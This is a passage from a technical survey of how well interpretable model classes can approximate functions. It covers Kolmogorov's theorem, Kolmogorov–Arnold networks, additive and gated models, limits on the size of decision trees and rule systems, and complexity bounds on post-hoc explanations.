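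After training, a search program can replace each curve with a formula. This is much easier than searching for one formula in all the inputs, because each curve has only one variable. But some simple laws don't suit sums of curves. For example, Phan and colleagues report that their models can't approximate division compactly, and they recommend models with explicit pair terms if the true function consists of a few low-order interactions between the original inputs.

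### Kolmogorov's theorem

A PNAM combines its inputs linearly before it applies the curves. If each input can first pass through a curve of its own, a fixed number of curves is enough for every continuous function. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that any continuous $f$ on the unit cube in $n$ dimensions can be written as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\!\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\psi_{qp}(x_p)\right).$$

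This is an exact equality. A function of two inputs uses ten inner curves $\psi_{qp}$ and five outer curves $\Phi_q$, and a function of ten inputs uses 210 inner curves and 21 outer curves. For a given number of inputs, only the outer curves depend on $f$.

Sums of one-variable curves can carry enough information to build a lookup table for several inputs. For two inputs between 0 and 1, one curve can return the first decimal digit of $x_1$, and another can return ten times the first decimal digit of $x_2$. For $x_1=0.37$ and $x_2=0.52$, the sum is $3+10\times5=53$. These digits divide the square into 100 cells, each with a different sum, so one outer curve can store a separate value for every cell.

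Rounding jumps from one step to the next, but the inner curves are continuous and must climb between steps, so the addresses are unreliable in narrow gaps between the cells. Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, explains how the $2n+1$ terms solve this. Each term uses a shifted copy of the grid, placed so that each coordinate of a point falls into a gap in at most one copy. At most $n$ of the $2n+1$ copies are then unreliable at any point, and the point lies inside a cell in the majority of copies. Kolmogorov's construction repeats this with smaller and smaller steps, which gives the inner curves fractal graphs.

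Later versions of the theorem need fewer different curves. Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, recounts that one outer curve can serve in all $2n+1$ places and the inner curves can be shifted and rescaled copies of a single curve. Any two functions of ten inputs then differ only in their outer curve, which would fit on a single graph. Nobody could learn much from that graph, though, because it arranges small cells of the input space in an order that has little to do with what the inputs mean.

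### The dispute over relevance

In 1987, Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that Kolmogorov's theorem could help explain what multilayer networks can do. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, objected that the inner curves are far from smooth, while a network needs smooth parts to generalise from examples and tolerate noise. A better construction cannot always remove the roughness, since Vitushkin had proved in 1954 that some functions of several variables have no exact representation by differentiable one-variable functions. Poggio and Girosi also objected that a learning method needs fixed units with adjustable parameters, whereas Kolmogorov's outer curves have no fixed form and take at least as many bits to describe as $f$ itself. They called an exact representation of this kind "hopeless", and in the subtitle of their journal article *Representation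 Properties of Networks* (1989) they called the theorem irrelevant.

Kůrková replied that networks only have to approximate $f$. The rough curves are limits of smooth staircases, which sums of S-shaped units can approximate as closely as we like. Replacing every curve in the theorem with a staircase gives an ordinary network with two hidden layers that approximates $f$ to within any tolerance. The staircases answer both objections because they are smooth and have adjustable parameters. Kůrková's direct construction also gave an upper bound on the number of units, which Cybenko's indirect proof for one hidden layer did not.

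The reply succeeds on universality but does little for readability. A close approximation to a fractal curve has a very large number of small steps, and the theorem does not guarantee that smooth curves with a recognisable shape exist for a given target.

### Networks with a curve on every connection

In 2024, Liu and colleagues turned the formula into a practical architecture in *KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies a learnable curve instead of a single weight, and each node only adds:

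$$h_k^{(\ell)}=\sum_j\psi_{kj}^{(\ell)}\!\left(h_j^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

The curves combine a fixed smooth function with a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Unlike Kolmogorov's inner curves, they are fitted to the data, and the network can have any number of layers. A PNAM is the special case in which the inner curves are straight lines.

Inner curves can make the representation of some functions very compact. For positive inputs, $x_1x_2=\exp(\log x_1+\log x_2)$ takes one hidden node and three curves. Reversing the sign of one logarithm gives division, which PNAMs handle badly. For inputs of any sign, two hidden nodes can compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2$, and the product is half the square of the first sum minus half the second sum.

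Ismailov points out that the approximation theorem in the 2024 paper covers only targets that already have a KAN representation with smooth curves, so it doesn't show that KANs are universal. Universality is easy to prove if the curves are unrestricted, since KANs with one hidden layer include all ordinary networks with one hidden layer. To find how little variety the curves need, Ismailov restricts each connection to either a straight line or one fixed continuous function $\sigma$. With two hidden layers, these KANs are universal exactly when $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, the same condition that Leshno and colleagues found for activation functions. If the number of layers is unlimited, the only requirement is that $\sigma$ is not a straight line.

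Take $\sigma(t)=t^3$ as an example. Since

$$(t+1)^3-t^3=3t^2+3t+1,$$

a network can subtract two shifted cubes, remove the linear part and obtain $t^2$. Squares give products, because $fg=\tfrac12\left[(f+g)^2-f^2-g^2\right]$. Repeated products give every polynomial, and polynomials are universal. By the same result, splines of a fixed degree with a fixed set of joints are enough for universality, provided that the network can grow deeper.

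A universal KAN can be built entirely from simple curves, whereas in Kolmogorov's own formula all the complexity is in the curves. The complexity of a deep KAN comes from feeding each layer into the next. Even a chain of four parabolas is a polynomial of degree 16. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symbolic—KAN* that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an ordinary network. In their alternative, each unit forms projections and starts with a weighted mixture of functions from a list that includes $x^2$, $\sin x$ and $e^x$. During training, gates sharpen the mixture until each unit keeps one function of one projection, and other gates remove whole units. The trained network is already a formula, although its length depends on how many units remain. They add that such formulas do not fully solve the problem of predicting outside the range of the data.

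### Whether the formulas are stable

The usual way to get a formula from a standard KAN is to match each trained curve separately to the best-fitting function from a list. Several functions may fit almost equally well. Between −0.5 and 0.5, $\cos x$ and $1-x^2/2$ differ by less than 0.003, so small changes in training could decide which one the procedure selects. At $x=3$, $\cos x$ is about −0.99 and $1-x^2/2$ is −3.5, so the choice matters a great deal to anyone who treats the formula as a law.

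Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared this procedure with one that tests candidates inside the network. Their greedy method temporarily replaces one curve with a candidate function, retrains the whole network for 100 steps, measures its error and restores the original. Trying all 25 functions on the list takes 2,500 training steps per curve. The method then keeps the function with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. A variant that needs less computation uses gates to learn which function to choose during training, but it produced no successful run on two of the ten test problems at the reference setting.

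Sovrano and colleagues ran their tests on ten formulas from physics, varying the width of the network, the strength of the regularisation and the number of pruning rounds. Greedy selection inside the network had the lowest median test error on seven formulas. Separate fitting did best on the other three, with networks that used a different type of curve in place of splines.

Some differences are very large. On a formula that gives the force of friction as the product of two inputs, separate fitting had a median squared error of 9.49, even though the networks contained units designed to multiply. Greedy selection combined with the other type of curve reduced this to 0.0212. On a formula for kinetic energy, separate fitting had a mean error of about 1,310 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, compared with a mean error of 0.735 for greedy selection.

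These results show that separate fitting is fragile, but they are weaker evidence that the alternative finds the same formula each time. The main measure is test error, and Sovrano and colleagues assess the formulas' consistency only qualitatively. Two formulas can have equally low error on test data from the training range and still differ outside it, as the cosine and the parabola do.

### Coefficients that change from case to case

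Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks in 2018. These keep the form of a linear model but let the coefficients depend on the input:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

The features $h_i$ can be the original inputs or concepts that the model learns, and a neural network computes the coefficients $\theta_i(x)$. For one person the model might be $0.5\times(\text{prior offences})-0.04\times(\text{age})$, and for another the same features would have different coefficients.

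Without further conditions, this form does not restrict which functions the model can represent. If one of the features is the constant $h_0(x)=1$, then for any target $g$ we can set $\theta_0(x)=g(x)$ and all the other coefficients to zero, and the model equals $g$. Its explanation of every prediction is that the baseline equals the prediction and no input matters. If the network that computes $\theta_0$ comes from a universal class, the whole model does too, and all the computation takes place inside a coefficient that nobody can read.

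Removing the constant feature doesn't make the explanations unique. A model of $x_1x_2$ can give $x_1$ the coefficient $x_2$ and give $x_2$ the coefficient 0, or the reverse. Both versions make the same predictions everywhere, but each attributes the whole result to a different input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want the coefficients to be stable, so that the model behaves near each case like the linear model it displays there. During training they penalise the size of

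$$\nabla f(x)-\sum_i\theta_i(x)\nabla h_i(x),$$

which compares how the prediction actually responds to small changes in the input with how it would respond if the coefficients stayed fixed. The version that puts everything into the baseline now pays a price. Its displayed coefficients imply no response at all, so the mismatch is the full gradient of $g$.

If the baseline can still vary, however, the model can represent any smooth function $g$ without incurring the penalty. With the original inputs as features, we set each coefficient to the slope $\partial g/\partial x_i$ and the baseline to $g$ minus the weighted sum of the inputs. For $g=x_1x_2$ at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=4$, the coefficients are 4 and 2 and the baseline is −8, which gives $4\times2+2\times4-8=8$. The penalty then determines what the coefficients mean without limiting which smooth functions the model can represent. The coefficients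 describe the effect of small changes around one case, which we could also compute from the gradient of an ordinary network.

Holding the baseline fixed makes the penalty a real restriction, because the penalty can then be zero everywhere only if doubling all the inputs doubles the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Doubling two inputs multiplies their product by four, so a designer modeling that product has to choose between accuracy and stability.

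### Gated additive experts

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, control the varying coefficients in a different way. Their model gives each input several curves, called experts, and mixes them with weights that depend on all the inputs:

$$\hat y=\omega_0+\sum_i o_i,\qquad o_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_{ik}(x)\,g_{ik}(x_i).$$

The weights $r_{ik}(x)$ are positive and add up to 1 for each input, so the contribution $o_i$ lies between the lowest and highest expert outputs at that value of $x_i$. A graph can show these limits as a band. With one expert per input, the band shrinks to a single curve and the model is additive.

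Two experts for $x_1$, the lines $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$, can represent the product $x_1x_2$ exactly when both inputs are between −1 and 1. The weight on $2x_1$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14x_2$, and the rest is on $-2x_1$. At $x_2=1$ the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so the contribution is $x_1$. At $x_2=-1$ the weights are swapped, so the contribution is $-x_1$. However, the model attributes the entire product to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The band for $x_1$ shows that its effect can be positive or negative, but only the weights show that the sign depends on $x_2$.

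Xiong and colleagues use this construction to prove that their models can approximate any additive model with pair terms. Their theorem covers only that class, but the weights are flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. We can spread many points over the input space and give one input a constant expert for each point, equal to the target's value there. The gates can put nearly all the weight on the points closest to the case being predicted, and with enough points the prediction is as close to the target as we like. The resulting model has the same problem as the unconstrained baseline. It attributes the whole prediction to one input, and that input's graph is a flat band from the lowest stored value to the highest.

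Some researchers would call even a lookup of this kind interpretable. Tjoa and Guan (2021), in *Two Instances of Interpretable Neural Network for Universal Approximations*, build networks in which each neuron stores one example. They mean something weaker by "universal" than the classical theorems do, namely that the network reproduces every example in the dataset used to build it. For the three points $(0,3)$, $(0.5,2)$ and $(1,1)$, with $\sigma$ the usual S-shaped function, the network is

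$$3\sigma(20x+5)-\sigma(20x-5)-\sigma(20x-15).$$

A user can trace a prediction back to the stored examples most like it, which may be useful. But the network is no shorter a description of the data than the list of examples, because it needs one neuron for each example.

To discourage such solutions, Xiong and colleagues add a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the variance among the experts for each input. A large $\lambda$ makes the experts so similar that the weights no longer matter and the model becomes additive. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the effect of $x_1$ was $x_1-\tfrac12$ plus a wave whose sign depended on whether $x_2$ was 1 or −1. The two waves cancel on average, so an additive network fitted a nearly straight line. The gated model recovered both waves and displayed them as the edges of a band.

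Xiong and colleagues count one component per input in each explanation, compared with a number of components that grows as $n^2$ in models with pair terms. They don't count the gates. Every input can affect the weights of every other input, so a reader still has about $n^2$ influences to examine. Each gate score is a sum with one term per input, so the reader can at least isolate how $x_2$ shifts the weights for $x_1$.

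They also propose a measure of how additive a trained model is. For each input, they compute the share of the variance in its contribution that the input's own value explains, and then average the shares. A strictly additive model scores 1, but a high score doesn't show that a model is nearly additive. Suppose a model with ten independent inputs computes only $x_1x_2$, with both uniform between −1 and 1, and includes the whole product in $x_1$'s contribution. The share for $x_1$ is close to 0. The other nine contributions never vary, and the formula counts each of them as fully additive. The model therefore scores about 0.9, even though its output is purely an interaction.

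## How large a readable approximation must be

A person can read only a model of limited size. The size needed for a close approximation depends on the target function, the error allowed and the kind of parts the model may use. Some simple targets need a million parts of one kind but only one part of another kind.

### Parity

The parity of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each question in a decision tree tests only one bit. If the path to a leaf skips some bit, two inputs that differ only in that bit both reach the leaf and get the same prediction. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so the tree is wrong about one of them. A tree that computes parity exactly must therefore test all $n$ bits on every path, which gives each of the $2^n$ inputs its own leaf. For $n=20$ that is 1,048,576 leaves, or about 21,000 pages at 50 leaves per page.

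Allowing some errors does little to reduce the size of the tree needed. If all inputs are equally common, a leaf that leaves any bit untested is right for exactly half of its inputs. Only leaves at full depth do better, and each covers a single input. A tree with 1,000 leaves is therefore right at most 50.05% of the time, and 90% accuracy requires at least 838,861 leaves.

A person can still follow any one path through the full tree, since it has only 20 questions. But someone who followed a few paths would probably not notice that only the number of ones matters. With $s=x_1+\dots+x_n$, the formula

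$$\tfrac12\left(1-\cos \pi s\right)$$

gives the parity exactly. This is one curve of one projection, so a projected additive model can compute parity with a single term. A tree whose questions may compare $s$ with a threshold needs 21 leaves, one for each possible value of $s$. If "Is $s$ odd?" is an allowed question, two leaves are enough.

The size of a readable model therefore depends on its building blocks, so a count of leaves or curves means little unless we know what each one may contain. Allowing more kinds of blocks can make a model far smaller, but only if one of the new kinds suits the target. For example, pair terms don't help with the parity of three or more bits, which is the product of all the bits (up to sign) when they are coded as −1 and 1.

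### Rule systems with a limit on the number of rules

Fuzzy rule systems, which engineers use to control machines, were among the early readable models with a universality theorem. A rule might be "if the temperature is about 20 degrees and the pressure is low, open the valve halfway". Each rule applies to a degree between 0 and 1, and in the common Sugeno form the output is the average of the rules' outputs, weighted by these degrees. With enough rules, such systems can approximate any continuous function on a closed bounded region. But a system that describes each of ten inputs by five levels and has one rule for every combination needs $5^{10}$ rules, nearly ten million.

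In *Sugeno controllers with a bounded number of rules are nowhere dense* (1999), Moser examined how well these controllers can approximate functions when the number of rules has a fixed limit. A set of functions is dense, or universal, if it comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function. It is *nowhere dense* if, for any target function and any tolerance, we can change the target by less than the tolerance and get a function that every member of the set misses by at least some positive margin. A line drawn on a sheet of paper is nowhere dense in the same sense, because close to any point on the sheet there is a small disc that the line doesn't touch.

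This is much stronger than not being universal. For instance, the continuous functions that are positive at 0 are not dense, but they include every continuous function sufficiently close to any one of them.

To see how the gaps arise, suppose a tree on one input has 50 leaves, and add to any target a very rapid wave between −0.01 and 0.01. The tree's output is constant on each of 50 stretches, and at least one stretch contains a full period of the wave. Within that period, the tree must miss the new target by nearly 0.01 at either the crest or the trough. Changing the target by at most 0.01 is therefore enough to make every 50-leaf tree miss it by almost that much.

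Moser concluded that fuzzy controllers are universal only because the number of rules can grow, not because their parameters are so varied. Tikk, Baranyi and Patton (2002), in *Polytopic and TS models are nowhere dense in the approximation model space*, proved the same for two related families of control models with finitely many components. No universality theorem can therefore justify a rule system whose size is fixed in advance. Small rule systems may still be accurate on the targets engineers care about, which rarely contain tiny rapid waves.

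### Small networks with very long numbers

Some networks are universal at a fixed size, unlike those in the classical theorem. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) describes one that uses only sines and arcsines as activations. Such networks depend on unusual activations, as does the single hidden unit that Leshno and colleagues described for functions of one variable. The network in Shen and Yang's *Deep Network Approximation* (2021) uses 11 layers of $36d(2d+1)$ units for $d$ inputs, or 3,960 units in total for two inputs.

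The exact minimum is $d+1$ hidden units, as Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, proved. Two inputs therefore take three units, and no network with fewer is universal, whatever its depth and whatever reasonable activation it uses. Their network works as a lookup table:

1. The first $d$ units round each input down to a point on a grid.
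2. A weighted sum combines the rounded values into the number of a grid cell, much as Kolmogorov's inner curves produce an address.
3. The last unit adds this cell number to one enormous integer, which stores the target's rounded value for every cell as a string of digits. The activation returns the digit for the cell in question.

A smaller tolerance needs a finer grid, so the integer gets longer while the network stays the same size. Suppose the target never changes by more than the largest change in any input, and the tolerance is 0.1. The grid then has 21 values per input. In the most economical version by Cheng and colleagues, each cell after the first takes one base-5 digit, because the rounded values of neighbouring cells differ by at most two steps in either direction. The integer has about 1,000 bits for two inputs. With ten inputs, the network has 11 hidden units and the integer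 has about 39 trillion bits, or nearly five terabytes. Cheng and colleagues also show that no other way of storing the functions can reduce the growth in bits by more than a constant factor.

The activation in this network is intricate, but they also give a simpler one, which equals $2^t-1$ for negative $t$ and rounds all other numbers down. With it, $d+3$ units are enough. Someone could draw the whole network on a card and understand each operation, yet learn almost nothing about the function, because it is encoded in the digits of the parameters. A readable model therefore needs parameters with few digits as well as few, simple parts, which is one reason to measure size by the length of a full description.

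### How the number of parts grows with the number of inputs

If the parts are ordinary and their numbers are short, more accuracy requires more parts. *A survey on universal approximation and its limits in soft computing techniques* (Tikk, Kóczy and Gedeon, 2003) recommends working out how the number of parts depends on the required accuracy, so that a designer can choose a compromise between the two. It points out that this is possible only if we know something about the smoothness of the target. Without that knowledge, the target might always vary on a finer scale than the model can match.

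For projected additive models, Phan and colleagues prove a rate for targets with $s$ continuous derivatives, all within a fixed bound. With $M$ projections of $N$ inputs, the best model's worst-case error is at most a constant times

$$M^{-s/(N-1)}.$$

A polynomial of degree $P$ can approximate such a target with an error of order $P^{-s}$, and a polynomial of degree $P$ in $N$ inputs is exactly a sum of at most $(P+1)^{N-1}$ curves of projections. With $M$ projections we can therefore use a degree of about $M^{1/(N-1)}$, which gives the rate $M^{-s/(N-1)}$. Vitaly Maiorov proved in 1999 that no choice of projections and curves can improve the exponent for all targets of a given smoothness.

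To get an error of 0.1 with the constant set to 1, we need $M=10^{(N-1)/s}$. For 17 inputs, this gives:

| Derivatives $s$ | Projections for an error of 0.1 | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $10^{16}$ | 65,536 times |
| 2 | $10^{8}$ | 256 times |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 times |
| 8 | 100 | 4 times |
| 16 | 10 | 2 times |

The middle column, unlike the last, depends on the constant, which changes with $s$, $N$ and the size of the derivatives. For example, $\sin 10x$ has derivatives of every order, but its sixteenth derivative reaches $10^{16}$. The bottom row therefore describes only targets that vary very gently, and even for those, 10 projections is only a rough estimate.

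The number of parts needed for a given accuracy can thus grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Smoothness slows this growth, since the exponent is $(N-1)/s$, but the growth can still be exponential when the smoothness $s$ is fixed.

Upper bounds of this kind can far exceed the number of projections needed for a particular target. For a polynomial of degree 2 in 17 inputs, the bound $(P+1)^{N-1}$ is $3^{16}$, or about 43 million projections. Phan and colleagues also give a bound that is tighter when there are many inputs, and here it is 171. But 17 projections are always enough, because rotating the axes removes every product of two different inputs and leaves a sum of one-variable functions.

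Real data may also be much easier than the worst case. Phan and colleagues predicted a property of mathematical knots called the signature, which takes one of 14 values in their data, from 17 other measurements of each knot. On test data, an ordinary network was 95.8% accurate and a plain neural additive model 92.4%. Projected models reached 93.6% with 8 projections, 95.0% with 17 and 95.9% with 64. The choice of projections mattered as much as their number, since 17 random projections, held fixed during training, gave only 88.8%. So 64 projections were enough to match the network, while the worst-case formula for $s=2$ gives a hundred million. But each projection has a separate curve for each of the 14 possible answers, so the model with 64 projections has 896 curves, which is too many to read.

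### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the structure of the target

The 2024 paper that introduced KANs reported that they can beat the curse of dimensionality. Its theorem covers only targets with a smooth KAN representation. For these targets, the error shrinks like $G^{-(k+1)}$ as $G$ grows, where $G$ is the number of pieces in each spline and $k$ is the degree of the splines. The exponent doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

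Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, considered all functions of $d$ inputs whose derivatives up to order $n$ are at most 1 in size, with or without such a representation. If a KAN architecture with spline curves, of any depth, can approximate every one of them within $\varepsilon$, then its number of spline coefficients is at least

$$c\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/(4n)}.$$

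The bound holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $\varepsilon_0$, and neither $c$ nor $\varepsilon_0$ depends on $d$. With $n=1$ and $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0/16$, for example, the bound is $c\times2^d$, which doubles with each additional input.

The proof counts patterns:

1. Divide the unit cube into $m^d$ cells and place either a small smooth bump or nothing in each. This gives $2^{m^d}$ functions. Their derivatives stay within the limit if the height of the bumps is at most a constant times $m^{-n}$.
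2. Choose $m$ so that the bumps can be $3\varepsilon$ high. An architecture that approximates all these functions within $\varepsilon$ must then be able to produce every pattern of high and low values at the centres of the cells.
3. An ordinary network whose activation is a power of the positive part of its input can produce every pattern on at most about $W^2$ points, where $W$ is its number of parameters.
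4. Every spline KAN with $P$ coefficients equals such a network with at most a constant times $P^2$ parameters. Hence $P^4$ must be at least of order $m^d$.

Ni and colleagues prove this only for KANs whose curves are pure splines, without the added fixed smooth function.

They attribute the favourable rates to the structure of the targets, because ordinary networks can achieve these rates too. Suppose a target combines its $d$ inputs two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, and each step is a function of two variables with $n$ bounded derivatives. In 2017, Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio showed that a network with matching connections needs only about $(d-1)\varepsilon^{-2/n}$ units for an error of $\varepsilon$. For 17 inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, that is 160 units, again ignoring constants. The exponent depends on the number of inputs to each step, not the total number. However,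 the designer has to know which inputs to combine or find out from data.

In experiments by Ni and colleagues, the advantage of KANs over ordinary networks depended on whether inputs interacted. They trained both kinds of network on sums of squares of projections with 16 inputs. When each projection used a single input, KANs with a moderate number of parameters had much lower test errors. When each projection mixed several inputs, this advantage shrank sharply, and ordinary networks usually did better at the smallest sizes. At the largest size, KANs were ahead on all these targets. The researchers also trained both kinds on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with random labels, which left no structure to find. With up to 500,000 parameters, the best ordinary networks reproduced every label, while the best KANs reproduced 19.4%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

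### When a shallow tree exists

The parity example and the rates concern particular kinds of parts. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study more generally when small trees can approximate a given yes–no classification. A designer chooses a base class $\mathcal H$ of simple yes–no questions, and a tree may use any of them at its branching points. The error of a tree is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a case drawn from a distribution $P$. Keeping this average error small is a weaker requirement than closeness at every point, but the theory requires success under every distribution.

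A target is then

- **approximable** by $\mathcal H$ if, for every distribution and every $\varepsilon>0$, some finite tree has an error of at most $\varepsilon$
- **interpretable** by $\mathcal H$ if, in addition, a single function $f(\varepsilon)$ limits the depth needed, for every distribution, once $\varepsilon$ is small enough for that distribution
- **uniformly interpretable** by $\mathcal H$ if a single function limits the depth for every distribution and every $\varepsilon$ at once.

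"Interpretable" here refers only to the depth of the tree. The VC dimension of $\mathcal H$ is the largest number of points that its questions can divide in every possible way (three for straight lines in the plane). Bressan and colleagues prove that if this dimension is finite, there are only three possibilities, with no intermediate cases where the depth grows slowly for some targets and quickly for others. The target is either not approximable, approximable but not interpretable, or uniformly interpretable at a *constant* depth, which depends on neither the distribution nor the accuracy.

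The example is the unit ball. In the plane, the task is to decide whether a point lies inside a circle of radius 1. Each of the three cases corresponds to a different version of this task.

If the questions can only compare $x_1$ with a threshold, no tree can approximate the circle. Every question has the same answer for $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$, although the first point is inside the circle and the second is outside. If each point makes up half of the cases, every tree has an error of at least one half.

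If the questions can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle by cutting the plane into cells small enough to follow its edge. But no fixed depth is enough for every distribution. Suppose all the cases lie in a very thin ring around the edge, half just inside and half just outside. A tree of fixed depth has a limited number of lines, and each line separates the inside from the outside along only a short part of the ring. Elsewhere, neighbouring points on opposite sides of the edge end at the same leaf. As the ring gets thinner, the tree's error approaches one half.

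If no cases lie in a margin just outside the circle, the target becomes uniformly interpretable. A polygon then fits between the circle and the outer edge of the margin, and a tree can check the polygon's sides one at a time. The polygon needs 8 sides if the margin is 10% of the radius, and 23 if it is 1%. These trees make no errors under any distribution with no cases in the margin.

The choice of base class matters here as much as it did for parity. An additive model with two parabolas describes the circle exactly as $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$, without any margin. A tree that is allowed to split on whether $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$ needs only that one split.

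### Why the depth is constant

The proof depends on whether shallow trees can always do slightly better than guessing. Fix a small advantage $\gamma$, such as 0.1, and suppose first that for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth have an error above $\tfrac12-\gamma$. Then, for any proposed limit on depth as a function of error, we can mix infinitely many of these distributions into one on which the limit fails at smaller and smaller errors, so the target is not interpretable.

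Otherwise some depth $d$ gives an error of at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ on every distribution. This is the starting point of boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. In four steps, the proof turns the weak trees into one accurate tree:

1. Take any finite set of points. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some weighted vote among trees of depth $d$ gives the right answer a weight of at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ at every point in the set.
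2. Replace the weighted vote with a simple majority of $r$ trees. Uniform convergence, a result about how well samples represent a whole population, ensures that the majority is still right at every point. The number $r$ depends on $\gamma$, $d$ and the VC dimension, but not on how many points there are.
3. Put a copy of the second tree at every leaf of the first, a copy of the third at every leaf of the result, and so on. The combined tree computes the majority vote and has a depth of at most $rd$.
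4. Choose the points as a sufficiently large sample from $P$. By uniform convergence again, any tree of depth $rd$ that is right on the whole sample has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ under $P$.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger sample in the last step, but $r$ stays the same, and so does the depth. If the VC dimension is infinite, the second step fails. A more direct form of boosting still gives a depth of at most

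$$\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Bressan and colleagues don't know whether the depth must grow with the accuracy in that case.

### A constant can be very large

Parity of 20 bits is uniformly interpretable by single-bit questions, because a tree of depth 20, with 1,048,576 leaves, computes it exactly under every distribution. Every yes–no function of finitely many bits is uniformly interpretable for the same reason. The theorem only separates bounded depths from unbounded ones, but to read the tree, a person needs a bound of perhaps five or ten.

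The depths the proof guarantees are also large. If one question is always enough to be right 60% of the time, then $d=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$ in the boosting formula, and an error of 1% takes a depth of up to 196. The constant-depth argument bounds $r$ through a quantity that can be exponential in the VC dimension of the shallow trees. For the ball with a 10% margin, the octagon becomes a solid with flat faces when there are more inputs, with more than 5,000 faces in ten dimensions.

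Even when the depth is constant, different accuracies can require different trees. Bressan and colleagues give the example of separating 0 from the positive whole numbers with questions of the form "Is $x$ between 1 and $n$?". One question is always enough, but a smaller error requires a larger $n$. Here, too, the model has a fixed number of parts, but one of its parameters keeps growing.

### Finding the small tree

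A theorem that a small tree exists is of little use without a way to find the tree, and Bressan and colleagues don't address how to compute it. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, study a task that resembles turning a trained network into a readable tree. An algorithm can query a function at any input and also receives random examples. Some tree with $s$ leaves is guaranteed to compute the function exactly, and the algorithm must produce an accurate tree with at most $Cs$ leaves.

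They prove that this is NP-hard for every constant $C$, if the algorithm's error must be below a threshold that depends on $C$. An algorithm that always did this in reasonable time, even with $C=100$, would give fast randomised solutions to a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

The proof starts from the problem of choosing as few points of a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. Koch and colleagues turn each network into a function whose smallest tree is small if few points are enough and slightly larger if they aren't. They then take the parity of $r$ separate copies of the function. If the two tree sizes differ by a factor of $1+\delta$ for one copy, they differ by a factor of about $(1+\delta)^r$ for the combination, which exceeds any chosen constant when $r$ is large enough.

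This is a worst-case result, so an algorithm may still find small trees on particular datasets. For $n$ yes–no inputs, an exhaustive method finds a smallest tree in time that grows exponentially with $n$. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's faster 1989 algorithm guarantees only a tree with at most $n^{O(\log s)}$ leaves, where $s$ is the number of leaves in the true tree. If the exponent is $\log_2 s$, the limit for 20 inputs and a true tree of 16 leaves is $20^4 = 160{,}000$ leaves.

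## Limits on short and computable explanations

Instead of restricting a model, a designer can train a flexible black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that agreed with the black box on every input would be the same function and would make the black box unnecessary.

Perfect explanations of the same function can differ greatly in length, because a function can be written in many forms. For example, the decision tree for the parity of 20 bits is enormous, but it always gives the same answer as the instruction "check whether the number of ones is odd". We can conclude that a perfect explanation is as complex as the black box only if our measure of complexity depends on the function alone.

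### The shortest exact description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(f)$ of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes $K(f)$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Any yes–no function of 20 bits has a program of little more than 1,048,576 bits, which lists the answer for every input, but parity has a program of only a few dozen characters. Most functions have no such short program, because there are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits. Fewer than one function in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than its list of answers.

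Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove a "complexity gap theorem". If $K(g)$ is lower than $K(f)$ by more than a certain constant, the explanation $g$ differs from the model $f$ on at least one input. This follows directly from the definition, even without the constant. If $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ couldn't exceed $K(g)$. The theorem makes Rudin's argument precise, but it allows for an explanation that is wrong about only one person in a billion.

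Rao gets a stronger result for random functions by counting explanations. Let $f$ assign a random yes or no to each of $2^n$ inputs. The probability that a given explanation agrees with $f$ on more than three quarters of the inputs is at most $e^{-2^n/8}$. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations have at most $k$ bits, so if $k$ is small enough, probably none of them agrees with $f$ that often. For $n=20$, this argument works up to about 189,000 bits.

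Rao's theorem is too strong as stated, because it covers explanations almost as long as the full list of answers. With about 60% of that length, we can list the correct answers for 60% of the inputs and give the rest whichever answer is more common among them, which leaves errors on at most 20% of the inputs. Random functions are also a poor guide to useful models, because nobody can learn to predict them on new inputs.

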